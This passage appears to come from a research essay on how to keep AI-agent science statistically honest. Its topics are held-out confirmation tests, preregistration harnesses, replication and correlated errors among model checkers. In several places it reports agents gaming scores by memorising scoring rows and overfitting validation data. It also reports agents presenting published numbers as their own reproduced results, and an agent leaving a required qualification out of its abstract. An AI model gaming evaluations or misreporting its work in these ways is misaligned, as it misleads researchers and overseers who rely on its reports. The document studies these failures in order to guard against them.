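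Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on data they had shuffled to remove any real effects. At a nominal 10% error rate, it accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses in three collections. Fisher's older method of combining p-values accepted 17% to 31%. When the team removed a check that each test was relevant to the hypothesis, POPPER's error rate rose to between 13% and 34%. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 78% in one collection. The mathematics controls the error only if the agent designs relevant tests and calculates the p-values correctly.

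Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, welcome the approach because agents can try to refute a claim as easily as they can support it. They object that POPPER has only analysed existing databases, so it can't run the new experiments needed to distinguish causation from correlation. POPPER also doesn't address the operator's own file drawer. If an operator gives it 200 false hypotheses at α = 0.1, an average of up to 20 could pass, each with a correct total.

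### One test on data the search never touched

A simpler remedy is to let the agent search freely, fix the best-performing version, and test it once on new data. If the method has no effect, this test comes out positive 5% of the time, whether the agent tried 14 versions or 14,000. The search determines which version is tested but doesn't change its chance of a false positive, because the new data played no part in the choice.

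Gunsilius and colleagues ran simulations in which an employment support programme had a real effect, and GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on every dataset it searched. When they ran the analysis code it had written on new datasets with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The tests were therefore sound, which suggests that the agent's false positives on data without effects came from choosing analyses after seeing the results.

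Testing on new data can also detect real effects. When the support programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the agent's chosen analysis was significant on 68% of new datasets with the same effect. The correction based on replaying the agent, which needs no new data, detected the effect 49.5% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 98% and 88%. A failed confirmation is weak evidence against a small effect, so the new dataset has to be large enough to detect the effect the report claims.

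Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 untouched questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about six points. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 1,000 questions, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A rerun removes luck only from the parts of the experiment it changes. If the classifier agent reruns its winning version with new random seeds on the same test images, it removes the effect of a lucky seed, but a version that happened to suit those images will keep its advantage.

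The operator also has to count the confirmation tests. Of the 200 null runs, about 10 pass the first test. If the operator retests all 10 on new data, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass again. Retesting only the strongest result keeps that chance at 5%.

### Why the data works only once

If the winner fails its confirmation test, the agent may adjust it and test it again on the same data. The adjusted version depends on how the first one scored on that data, so its own score is no longer a fair test. After forty such attempts, the agent is again picking the best of forty, this time on the confirmation data.

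Using the scores from earlier runs to build a new one can inflate a result much more than picking the best run. Suppose the correct labels for 1,000 test images are coin flips, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. An agent submits 500 random guessers and sees each one's score. The best will get about 55%. But the agent can also take a majority vote of all 500, reversing the answers of every guesser that scored below 50%. Because each score contains a little information about the labels, the vote will get about 71% on these images, though it would score 50% on new ones.

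Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, limit this by telling the agent only whether a model beat the best one so far. Because each reply is one bit, there are few possible sequences of replies, and so few models the agent could have reached. For a search with 50 submissions and 5,000 validation examples, they can guarantee at 95% confidence that the first model's true accuracy is within 2.4 points of its measured accuracy. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences, and the margin grows to 4.7 points. The agents did at least as well with this feedback as with full scores.

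A result can still be right without the guarantee. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting in ordinary searches on eight datasets, even when agents saw full scores. The winning strategies were usually simple enough for a fresh agent to reproduce from a 32-token prompt, without access to the validation data. However, their validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples for most tasks, while the badly overfitted search in *cua-speedrun* had data from six models. When they gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means, validation results were more than 10% better than held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

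Some agents do this without being told to. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two agents on the same unsupervised task. One avoided changes that seemed too specific, even when this lowered its score somewhat, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. The paper recommends held-out evaluation as the default for such systems. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, would likewise withhold the evidence for the final verdict from agents, though they accept that agents need frequent feedback during a search.

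A harness can limit an agent to one confirmation test by storing the confirmation data where the agent can't read it and allowing the test to run only once. It can't stop an operator who has ten untouched datasets from running ten confirmations and publishing the one that passed. If there is no real effect, at least one of the ten will pass about 40% of the time at a 5% significance threshold. A reader can rule out this kind of selection only if the operator committed to a dataset and an analysis beforehand.

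## Preregistration and registered reports when the researcher is an agent

Many human scientists already commit to an analysis before they have any results, with mixed success.

### What registration has done for human research

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports.

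A success rate of 96% is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, studies with 90% power would find support for only 90% of them. A rate of 44% is about what one would expect if half the hypotheses were true and the studies had 83% power. The comparison may still make registered reports look better than they are, because researchers decide when to use the format and may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor in the difference.

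Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking (trying analyses until one comes out significant), such as results bunched just past the significance threshold, and found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced it. Only 44 of the 83 preregistered articles had a pre-analysis plan, which details the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. Articles with such a plan did show less p-hacking and publication bias, at least around the 5% threshold.

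The American Economic Association's trial registry, where many of these studies are listed, requires few details, and nobody vets the plans researchers upload. The plans are also voluntary, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made them compulsory.

In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) followed up hypotheses from the same registry and found no available result for 58% of them after eight or nine years. Of the results they found, 64% were null.

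The team then ran an experiment on the authors. Emailing them an empty results form did not change how many results became available. Sending a form the team had already filled in with whatever it could find raised the share available by about 6 percentage points, and offering research assistance or money as well had no further effect. About two-thirds of the newly available results were null, much the same as before, so these authors had apparently not been holding back null results in particular. When authors explained a missing result, they often said that the trial never produced data or that they hadn't got round to the analysis.

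An agent can finish a neglected analysis and fill in the form for very little money. That would help with results missing through neglect, but not with those the operator wants to hide.

### What a harness can enforce

A registry stores the plan, and readers have to compare it with the paper themselves. A harness can do more because the agent reads its data and runs its code through the harness.

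*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that preregisters an agent's brain imaging studies. Suppose an agent is testing whether the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. It writes a plan in a fixed format that gives the expected direction of the effect, the factors to adjust for, the number of tests and the criteria for success. The plan also names one group of participants for the main analysis and another for the replication. The harness hashes the plan and locks it before anyone reads the outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies the criteria. The model only drafts the text, and a script discards any number in the draft that differs from the results.

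The harness also checks how many tests the agent ran. It compares the number of tests in the plan, the number in the log and the number of features fitted, and corrects for the largest of the three. If the image classifier agent had registered one comparison and the log contained forty, the harness would correct for forty.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as a comparison picked from a broad search. It wrongly supported at most 3% of them, compared with 23% to 38% for language-model judges and simple rules. The language-model judges accepted findings distorted by differences between scanning sites even when they had evidence of the distortion. The system's low error rate is less impressive than it looks because its rules check for these flaws. The tradeoff is that the system supported at most 61% of the claims that earlier research backs.

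In *SlowLab* (2026), a test of agents on long experiments they can't undo, the run could not start unless all 167 locked files matched their hashes. But the lock left out the preregistration documents, and the researchers recorded those documents' hashes only after the run, from a version they had uploaded before it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) published the hash of its plan, but the only record of when the plan was frozen is in the researchers' own private repository. Readers can therefore check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but not when it was frozen.

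Simply giving the agent a plan is weaker still. *FARS* warns that agents may add experiments nobody asked for, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. Its harness therefore gives the agent one item of the plan at a time and checks that the output is complete.

### An agent that ignored its own rule

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reports five consecutive projects in which an agent running GPT-6.1-Sol chose its own question, did the research and wrote the paper. The agent had to save its plans before running the experiments that used them. A second agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed each draft with access to all the records.

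In one project, an agent tested whether satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of satellite images, help match wetlands with similar water conditions. The agent planned control tests with shuffled embeddings and different random seeds, and it wrote a rule for qualifying its claim before it saw the results. The controls produced changes as large as the real embeddings did, which suggests that the apparent improvement didn't come from the images. The abstract still presented the improvement without the qualification that the rule required.

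The reviewer caught this, and the agent rewrote its main result to say it had not shown that the embeddings caused an improvement. In another project, the abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that gave different results. The agent added the missing conditions after the review.

A script that compares numbers would have missed both problems, because the reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every draft and the faults were in what the abstracts emphasised. The plan still made the wetland case much easier to judge, since the reviewer could point to the agent's own rule instead of arguing about what a fair abstract would say. Decision rules also failed to stop most of Claude Code's runs under Alizadeh and colleagues' confirmatory prompt. Someone other than the author has to apply the rule, either a reviewer or, if the rule is precise enough,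 a program.

A human researcher can depart from a preregistered plan, as Fujimura did. Fujimura's own plan called for five new projects and excluded a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and dropped the last planned project. The paper reports this as a deviation, so readers can allow for it.

Others want registration to be a routine requirement for agents. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) introduces ReplicatorBench, which requires agents to preregister a plan for replicating a published study and bases part of their score on how well they follow it.

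### Two hundred pilots before the plan

These safeguards start when the plan is written, but an agent can search for a promising result before then. Suppose it runs 200 small pilots of methods that don't work, and a few pass by luck. The agent registers the best one, deposits the hash, and then runs the same code on the same data as its confirmation, which gives the same result. The report follows the plan and every hash matches, but the second run has added no evidence that the method works.

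Human researchers can also run pilots before they preregister, but few have the resources to run 200. The damage to the preregistration depends on how much of the confirmation data the pilots used.

| Data in the confirmation test | Chance that the best of 200 worthless methods passes |
|---|---|
| The same data as the pilots | Almost 100% |
| Half from the pilots, half new | About 65% |
| Only new data | 5% |

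These figures assume independent pilots and a one-sided test. The middle row shows that adding new data to the old isn't enough, because the winner's luck in the pilots still counts towards its final score.

A log that starts before the pilots would record all 200, and the harness could then correct for them. But the log would miss any pilots that the operator ran on another machine. Sealing the data until the agent and operator have fixed the plan protects the reader even from pilots nobody knows about. Someone trustworthy, such as a journal or a funding agency, has to hold the sealed data. Public data can't be sealed, because the operator can download another copy.

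Registered reports have the same loophole, because an operator could run the pilots, submit the most successful one as a plan and have reviewers accept it for its design. A journal could prevent this by holding the data itself. Since an agent can deliver its plan as working code, the journal could accept the plan, run the code on the sealed data and receive the result before the operator does. A human author can still abandon a registered report after seeing a disappointing result, but here the journal would already have that result.

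This only works for studies whose data a journal can hold, so it would not help with most laboratory experiments. Agents can also write plans with little effort, and a journal that accepts plans from anyone would need enough reviewers to read them. The guarantee of publication matters to the operator, but it matters to the agent only if developers build something similar into the training reward.

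### Waiting for the next model

Data that doesn't exist yet doesn't have to be hidden from the researcher. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. In such studies, a researcher can reword the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers it along with a list of eligible model families and criteria for inclusion. The official analysis uses the first eligible model released after registration.

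Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions whose answers they knew. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, where the true number is presumably zero. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the true rate is about 50%. They gave each task to 20 models under 11 configurations, which varied the prompt and settings. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries.

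| Test | Hacks on one model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| The team's own preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

For the last row, the team registered its plan on 25 March 2026 and used Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. At least 60% of hacks still failed when the researcher chose the most promising configuration to register, and at least 50% failed when all the models came from one company, though some of those samples were very small. The next model detected real effects about as well as a repeat measurement with the old one did. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible release.

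Many of the diary "hacks" may have been luck, because a model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 diaries about 31% of the time. Only two results in the whole diary table reached 59%, the level at which Thomas and colleagues say a one-sided test would be significant. The share of diary hacks that survived, 27%, is also close to what guessing would produce. This doesn't count against the protocol, whose purpose is to retest configurations that may have succeeded by luck, but the experiment gives little information about hacks that exploit a lasting bias shared by many models.

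Waiting for a new model without registering would not give the same protection. Grok 4.20 gave the desired answer under four configurations that had failed on the previous model, so a researcher who waited and then searched would have found a configuration that worked. Four of the six models released after the registration allowed at least one hack.

The protocol is also vulnerable to secret duplicate registrations. If each hack has a 27% chance of surviving and the chances are independent, a researcher who privately registers ten has a 96% chance that at least one survives. Thomas and colleagues point out that the AsPredicted registry blocks near-identical submissions and that the OSF registry makes registrations public after an embargo. Both measures help, but an agent could easily write ten plans that don't look alike.

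In these experiments, the protocol restrains a human who wants a particular answer. It could restrain agents too, and Thomas and colleagues propose building it into automated research systems. But it only applies when a language model does the measuring. A new model release wouldn't provide new test images for the classifier.

### When agents are the participants

A study of how one particular model behaves can't use this protocol either, because the next model is a different subject. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for ordinary preregistration in such studies, where AI agents replace human participants in, say, an economic game. Here too, the plan restrains the human who designs the experiment.

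These researchers have wide freedom in how they design and analyze an experiment. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the wording, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring like that in humans, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

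In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings and the rules for excluding answers. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced the hypothesis. Anyone who plans to test several models must list and report on all of them. Plans can include conditional steps, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

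In 2023, Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment takes seconds and costs about a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer limits the search. Both are partly right, since cheap runs make an undisclosed search more likely but also make it easy to finish the search before registering. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilots, but admits that dishonest researchers can lie. The disclosure would be more convincing if a harness had logged the pilots, and new data would be better still where the study allows it.

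### Room to explore

Fixed plans may prevent discoveries. Researchers often find something interesting while looking for something else, and a plan can commit them to an analysis that they later realise is poor. Vaccaro accepts both points and replies that preregistration only requires researchers to label exploratory work as exploratory. They can report a surprising result immediately and test it in a separate registered study.

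This reply is stronger for agents than for people. A person may sincerely misremember an idea that came from the data as one they had all along, but the order of entries in an agent's log shows whether the plan came before the result. Labels also needn't stop agents from exploring. The final papers in Fujimura's five projects made 83 claims, of which 54 were marked as exploratory in the records.

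Wei and colleagues allow exploration within the locked system. If a claim fails, the model can propose revised analyses, but it can't change the question, the datasets or the criteria, and the original claim keeps its failed verdict. The harness counts each new attempt when it corrects for multiple testing. A revised claim that passes has only exploratory support until the harness tests it on data held out from the search.

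An agent can write a new plan in minutes, but confirming each unexpected finding uses up fresh data. An operator with millions of untouched images can confirm many such findings, while one studying a rare disease may have enough patients to confirm only one.

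## Why independent replication is scarce and copies do not supply it

A preregistered plan and sealed data protect readers only if the operator cooperates or someone else controls the data. Replication doesn't need the operator's cooperation, as long as another team can rebuild the experiment.

### How replication supplies the missing null results

In the earlier example of 200 runs without a real effect, suppose the operator publishes the ten false positives and hides the rest. If another team tests each published claim once on new data, it will get 9.5 null results on average. Readers still can't see the hidden runs, but they now have similar null results. These deserve more weight than the ten successes because the team, unlike the operator, reports everything it finds.

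The team that repeats an experiment has to be willing to publish a null result. An operator repeating its own experiment has the same reason to hide a failure as it did the first time, but a competitor or a company about to pay for the method does not. Competitors may prefer a failure, so a replication needs a plan fixed in advance as much as the original study did.

A replication also needs enough data. If the true effect is one standard error, a replication the size of the original study would miss it about 83% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, the replicators would need about ten times as much data.

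Human scientists don't replicate much either, so agent research makes an existing shortage worse. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents against human replications from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which researchers retested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Only 39 claims had both a single pass-or-fail test and a replication with a documented plan, data and code. The paper attributes the small number to the scarcity of well-documented replications.

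### Why agent research gets fewer replicators

Agents can produce results faster than experts can check them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that results now take far less effort to produce because of AI, without a comparable reduction in the effort needed to verify them. A research community can keep up only while the total effort of checking results stays within its capacity.

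Suppose the experts in a field have 1,000 days a year for checking results, and each check takes five days. They can check 200 results, which is half of an annual output of 400. If agents raise the output to 4,000, the same experts can check only 5% of it, or 10% if AI tools halve the time per check. Five days may be close to what serious checking takes. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two agent-written papers because in-depth grading took experts days.

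The experts may also become less willing to check. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models reviewers who decide how much time to volunteer based on how much it contributes to science and what else they could do with it. Once research becomes easy enough to produce, reviewing capacity and verified knowledge stop growing and can fall, even if editors use the available reviewers as well as possible. This is a theoretical result, and it concerns peer review, which takes much less time than replication.

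Outsiders also can't replicate results that stay inside a company. A company whose agents find a better way to train models may use it without publishing it. This argument is based on incentives, and the amount of withheld research is hard to measure.

Outsiders may also lack the model that produced a published result. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anyone can check such a proof without the model, and the number of failed attempts before it doesn't affect whether it is valid. But a claim about how often the model solves such problems depends on those failures, and outsiders would need the model to replicate it.

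Few other fields have an equivalent of Lean. Terence Tao suggests building more infrastructure of this kind, such as large collaborative problems with software-verified solutions (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). An experiment that trains a large model has no such shortcut, because a replicator has to pay for the training again. Even when a company can afford forty training runs, there may be no outside critic who can afford one. This is also an argument rather than a finding, and it applies much less to small experiments like the image classifier.

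### Rerunning the code is not replication

Agents are already good at reproducing results from the original code and data. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, a study separate from the immigration experiments. They collected data and code from 54 papers and set 221 tasks, most of which asked for a particular published result. The team had run the code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. In ten of the 221 tasks, data or code was missing and the right answer was to say so.

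Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Much of the difference came from old code that needed repairs before it would run. Claude Code always fixed it, while Codex produced no answer in 17.8% of tasks. Because the team had excluded code that didn't work, these figures measure the agents' performance, not how much of social science is reproducible.

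The ten impossible tasks show how an agent can fail as a checker. The team ran every condition three times, giving 30 attempts per agent. One condition added the published paper to the materials. Another added both the paper and a confirmatory prompt, which told the agent to explore other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code recognised the task as impossible | Codex recognised the task as impossible |
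|---|---|---|
| Available code and data | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, plus the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed, they typically took numbers from the paper and presented them as their own results. Alizadeh and colleagues say the confirmatory prompt hurt both agents, but for Claude Code they compare it with runs without the paper. Claude Code did slightly better with the paper and the prompt (21 correct attempts) than with the paper alone (19), so its decline came from having the paper, not from the prompt. Codex fell from 27 correct attempts to 18 with the prompt, so the prompt probably did hurt it, although ten tasks are too few to be sure.

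The team found a similar problem in an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% on its social science tasks when they could see the papers' titles and authors. After the team removed these, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. An agent that can find or recall the published answer may report it without reproducing it, so a checker should get the materials without the answers.

Even from a perfect reproduction, readers learn very little about the file drawer. If an agent reports the best of forty classifiers and supplies the winner's code, data and random seed, anyone who reruns it will get the same score. All ten of the operator's false positives would pass this test. Many research systems described as closed-loop, meaning that they work without human help, are checked by little more than this. Ding and colleagues examined nine such systems and found that seven mechanically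 reran their own procedures. An eighth was reported as validated, but nobody outside had checked the validation. The ninth did have an external check, but it predates language-model agents.

### What agents can do with new data

In ReplicatorBench, an agent is given a paper and one of its claims, and must search the web for new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim holds. Human replicators found that 20 of the benchmark's 39 claims met their preregistered criteria and 19 did not. The search task is limited to claims for which suitable data existed online, of which there were 19.

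| Model | Verdict matched the human one (of 39) | Found at least one needed data source (of 19) | Found all needed data sources (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| o3 | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 | 11 | 3 |

GPT-5-mini did no better than an agent that always answered "the claim holds", which would have matched 20 verdicts. GPT-5 did clearly better, but its verdicts don't show that it could have replicated 30 studies by itself. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the replication data for the later stages, so that a failed search would not spoil the rest of the test. For about half of the claims, human researchers had collected these data in new experiments, which the agents could not run.

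GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for running the analysis, which was the easy part, but still got nine verdicts wrong. It agreed with the humans less often when it had to write the analysis code itself. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may search and interpret better, but they still can't download the results of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Why ten copies count as about one checker

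If human replicators are scarce, an operator might ask ten copies of a model to check a claim. But the copies share their training and will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made mistakes independently.

Suppose n checkers each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two checkers have a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. The average of the n judgements then has an error variance of

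σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

A group of independent checkers would achieve the same variance with only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members, which is the effective number of checkers. For ten copies with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of checkers | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.4 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

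If the correlation between copies is ρ, the effective number of independent copies can't exceed 1/ρ, however many the operator adds. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 1.25. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since the available measurements mostly compare different models rather than copies of the same one.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

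Models from the same family were only slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.44) than models from different families (0.39). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators would count as four to six independent judges. That comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a mistake most of them shared would not count as an error.

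*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, to check product labels, found a larger family effect. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though together they still did better than any single judge.

Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

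The overlap can be even greater in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

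All of these tasks have short answers, and errors in checking research may be either more or less alike than errors on such tasks. Copies don't always agree. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's data analyses differed even between runs with the same settings, and in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), separate AI runs often reached opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis. Disagreement between copies is therefore a useful warning that a result depends on arbitrary choices. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the result is sound, because the copies may have overlooked the same thing.

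In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock market data, following a project that had taken human researchers about 27 person-years. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. They disagreed, but they explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams had, and much of the disagreement was between the two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, largely through imitation. In trial runs where Gao and Xiao had not isolated the agents, some found and copied others' results.

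Copies can still do part of a replicator's job. If ten copies each test the winning classifier on a new set of images, the chance errors in the tests are independent, and the ten results together are much more precise than one. But if the original code lets test images into the training data and the model tends to overlook such leaks, all ten copies may repeat the mistake. The formula applies to these shared errors of judgement. An operator who gives every copy the same confirmatory prompt adds another shared source of error, which remains even if the operator switches to a different model.

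### Agents that try to refute a claim

Fa and Culjak propose using agents to attack claims instead of confirming them. Under their standard, a claim from an agent's analysis of existing data is incomplete until the agent has tried to refute it and reported the attempt. Journals would require a runnable analysis with each submission and encourage reviewers to have another agent try to refute it. Such checks used to take researchers too long, but they take almost no effort with agents. POPPER already partly works this way.

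In one example, two agents analyzed data from a US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no such link. The first found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27 (p = 0.0006). The second found that the same increase was associated with a score 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

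The results look contradictory partly because the units differ. Per 10 nmol/L, the second estimate is +0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. This interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis fails to detect the link but does not refute it, although it was supposed to rule the link out. Its interval is also more than twice as wide as the first agent's.

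The agents' prompts also restricted their choice of methods. The first agent had to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for factors such as income and education, while the second had to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The example shows that instructions can lead to opposite headlines, but not that agents without such instructions would find equally good arguments for both.

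The proposal also has a weakness, because an agent told to refute a claim can report selectively too. Suppose an effect is real and each test has a 90% chance of detecting it. An agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one null result (1 − 0.9²⁰), which it could report as a refutation. A refuting agent therefore needs a run log, a fixed plan and enough statistical power, like any other researcher.

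Gao and Xiao built a more disciplined version. One agent lists the defensible ways to analyse a paper's data, and a second discards the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. A third runs the remaining analyses, and a fourth checks its work. They applied this to ten published studies, and each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. The direction of the effect usually held, but statistical significance often did not, and for two papers none of the valid analyses supported the conclusion. The results depend on a model's judgement of what is valid, and in three papers the model judged the original main analysis invalid. A person should review those cases before concluding that the original authors were wrong.

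The cost argument fails when refuting a finding requires new measurements. Depressed people may get less vitamin D because they spend less time outdoors, and further analyses of the same survey may never settle whether low vitamin D causes depression or the reverse. A trial that randomly assigns some people to take vitamin D could settle this, but agents don't make it much cheaper to recruit patients and follow them for months.

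Replication is easier in machine learning because the experiment is itself a program. An agent can try to refute the classifier result by training the model again, which takes about as much compute as one original run. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to let agents repeat experiments in other sciences too. Someone will still need to check what the machines measured. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of new materials, and later scrutiny raised questions about how those materials had been identified.

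### Choosing which claims people should replicate

Agents can do some of the sorting before people review the work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that filters out invalid solutions in AI-written mathematics while trying not to discard valid ones. One step flags possible errors and another checks whether they are real. Human experts confirmed some of the system's findings. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science* would have people approve or reject each assumption that an AI adds, and leave the reasoning that follows to automated checks. Reviewing assumptions seems a good use of human time, since different models may share the same mistaken ones.

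That still leaves far more claims than people can replicate, and which to choose depends on the purpose. Random sampling is best for learning how reliable the literature is. If researchers randomly choose 50 of 1,000 claims, replicate them with good statistical power and find that 20 fail, the failure rate for the whole set is about 40%, give or take 14 points. Readers can then discount the 950 untested claims by that rate. If the researchers had picked the 50 most surprising claims, they would have learned little about the rest. The sample should include claims that every AI checker passed, because errors the checkers share would otherwise go unnoticed.

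Replicating randomly chosen claims does little to deter omission unless the penalty is large. If a funder replicates 5% of claims, an operator who publishes a false positive has about a 4.75% chance of exposure. In the earlier model, where the gain from omission is d = 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 4.2 to deter omission, and the penalty used before was 1. A failed replication is a good reason to ask for the run log, but it doesn't prove selective reporting, since an honest report of a single experiment can also be a false positive.

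When a claim will guide a particular decision, the stakes can matter more than how doubtful the claim is. Suppose a replication costs $20,000 and exposes 95% of false claims. One claim has a 20% chance of being false, and acting on it would then waste $1 million, so replicating it prevents an average loss of $190,000. Another has a 60% chance of being false but would waste only $10,000, so replicating it prevents an average loss of $5,700. The funder should replicate the first claim, even though the second is more doubtful.

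A funder that can afford 50 replications could spend 30 on the claims with the most at stake and draw the other 20 at random. The smaller random sample would widen the margin of error from 14 percentage points to about 21, but the funder could still tell a mostly sound literature from a mostly false one. Operators should have no say in either choice and should not learn which claims the funder has picked until their reports are final.
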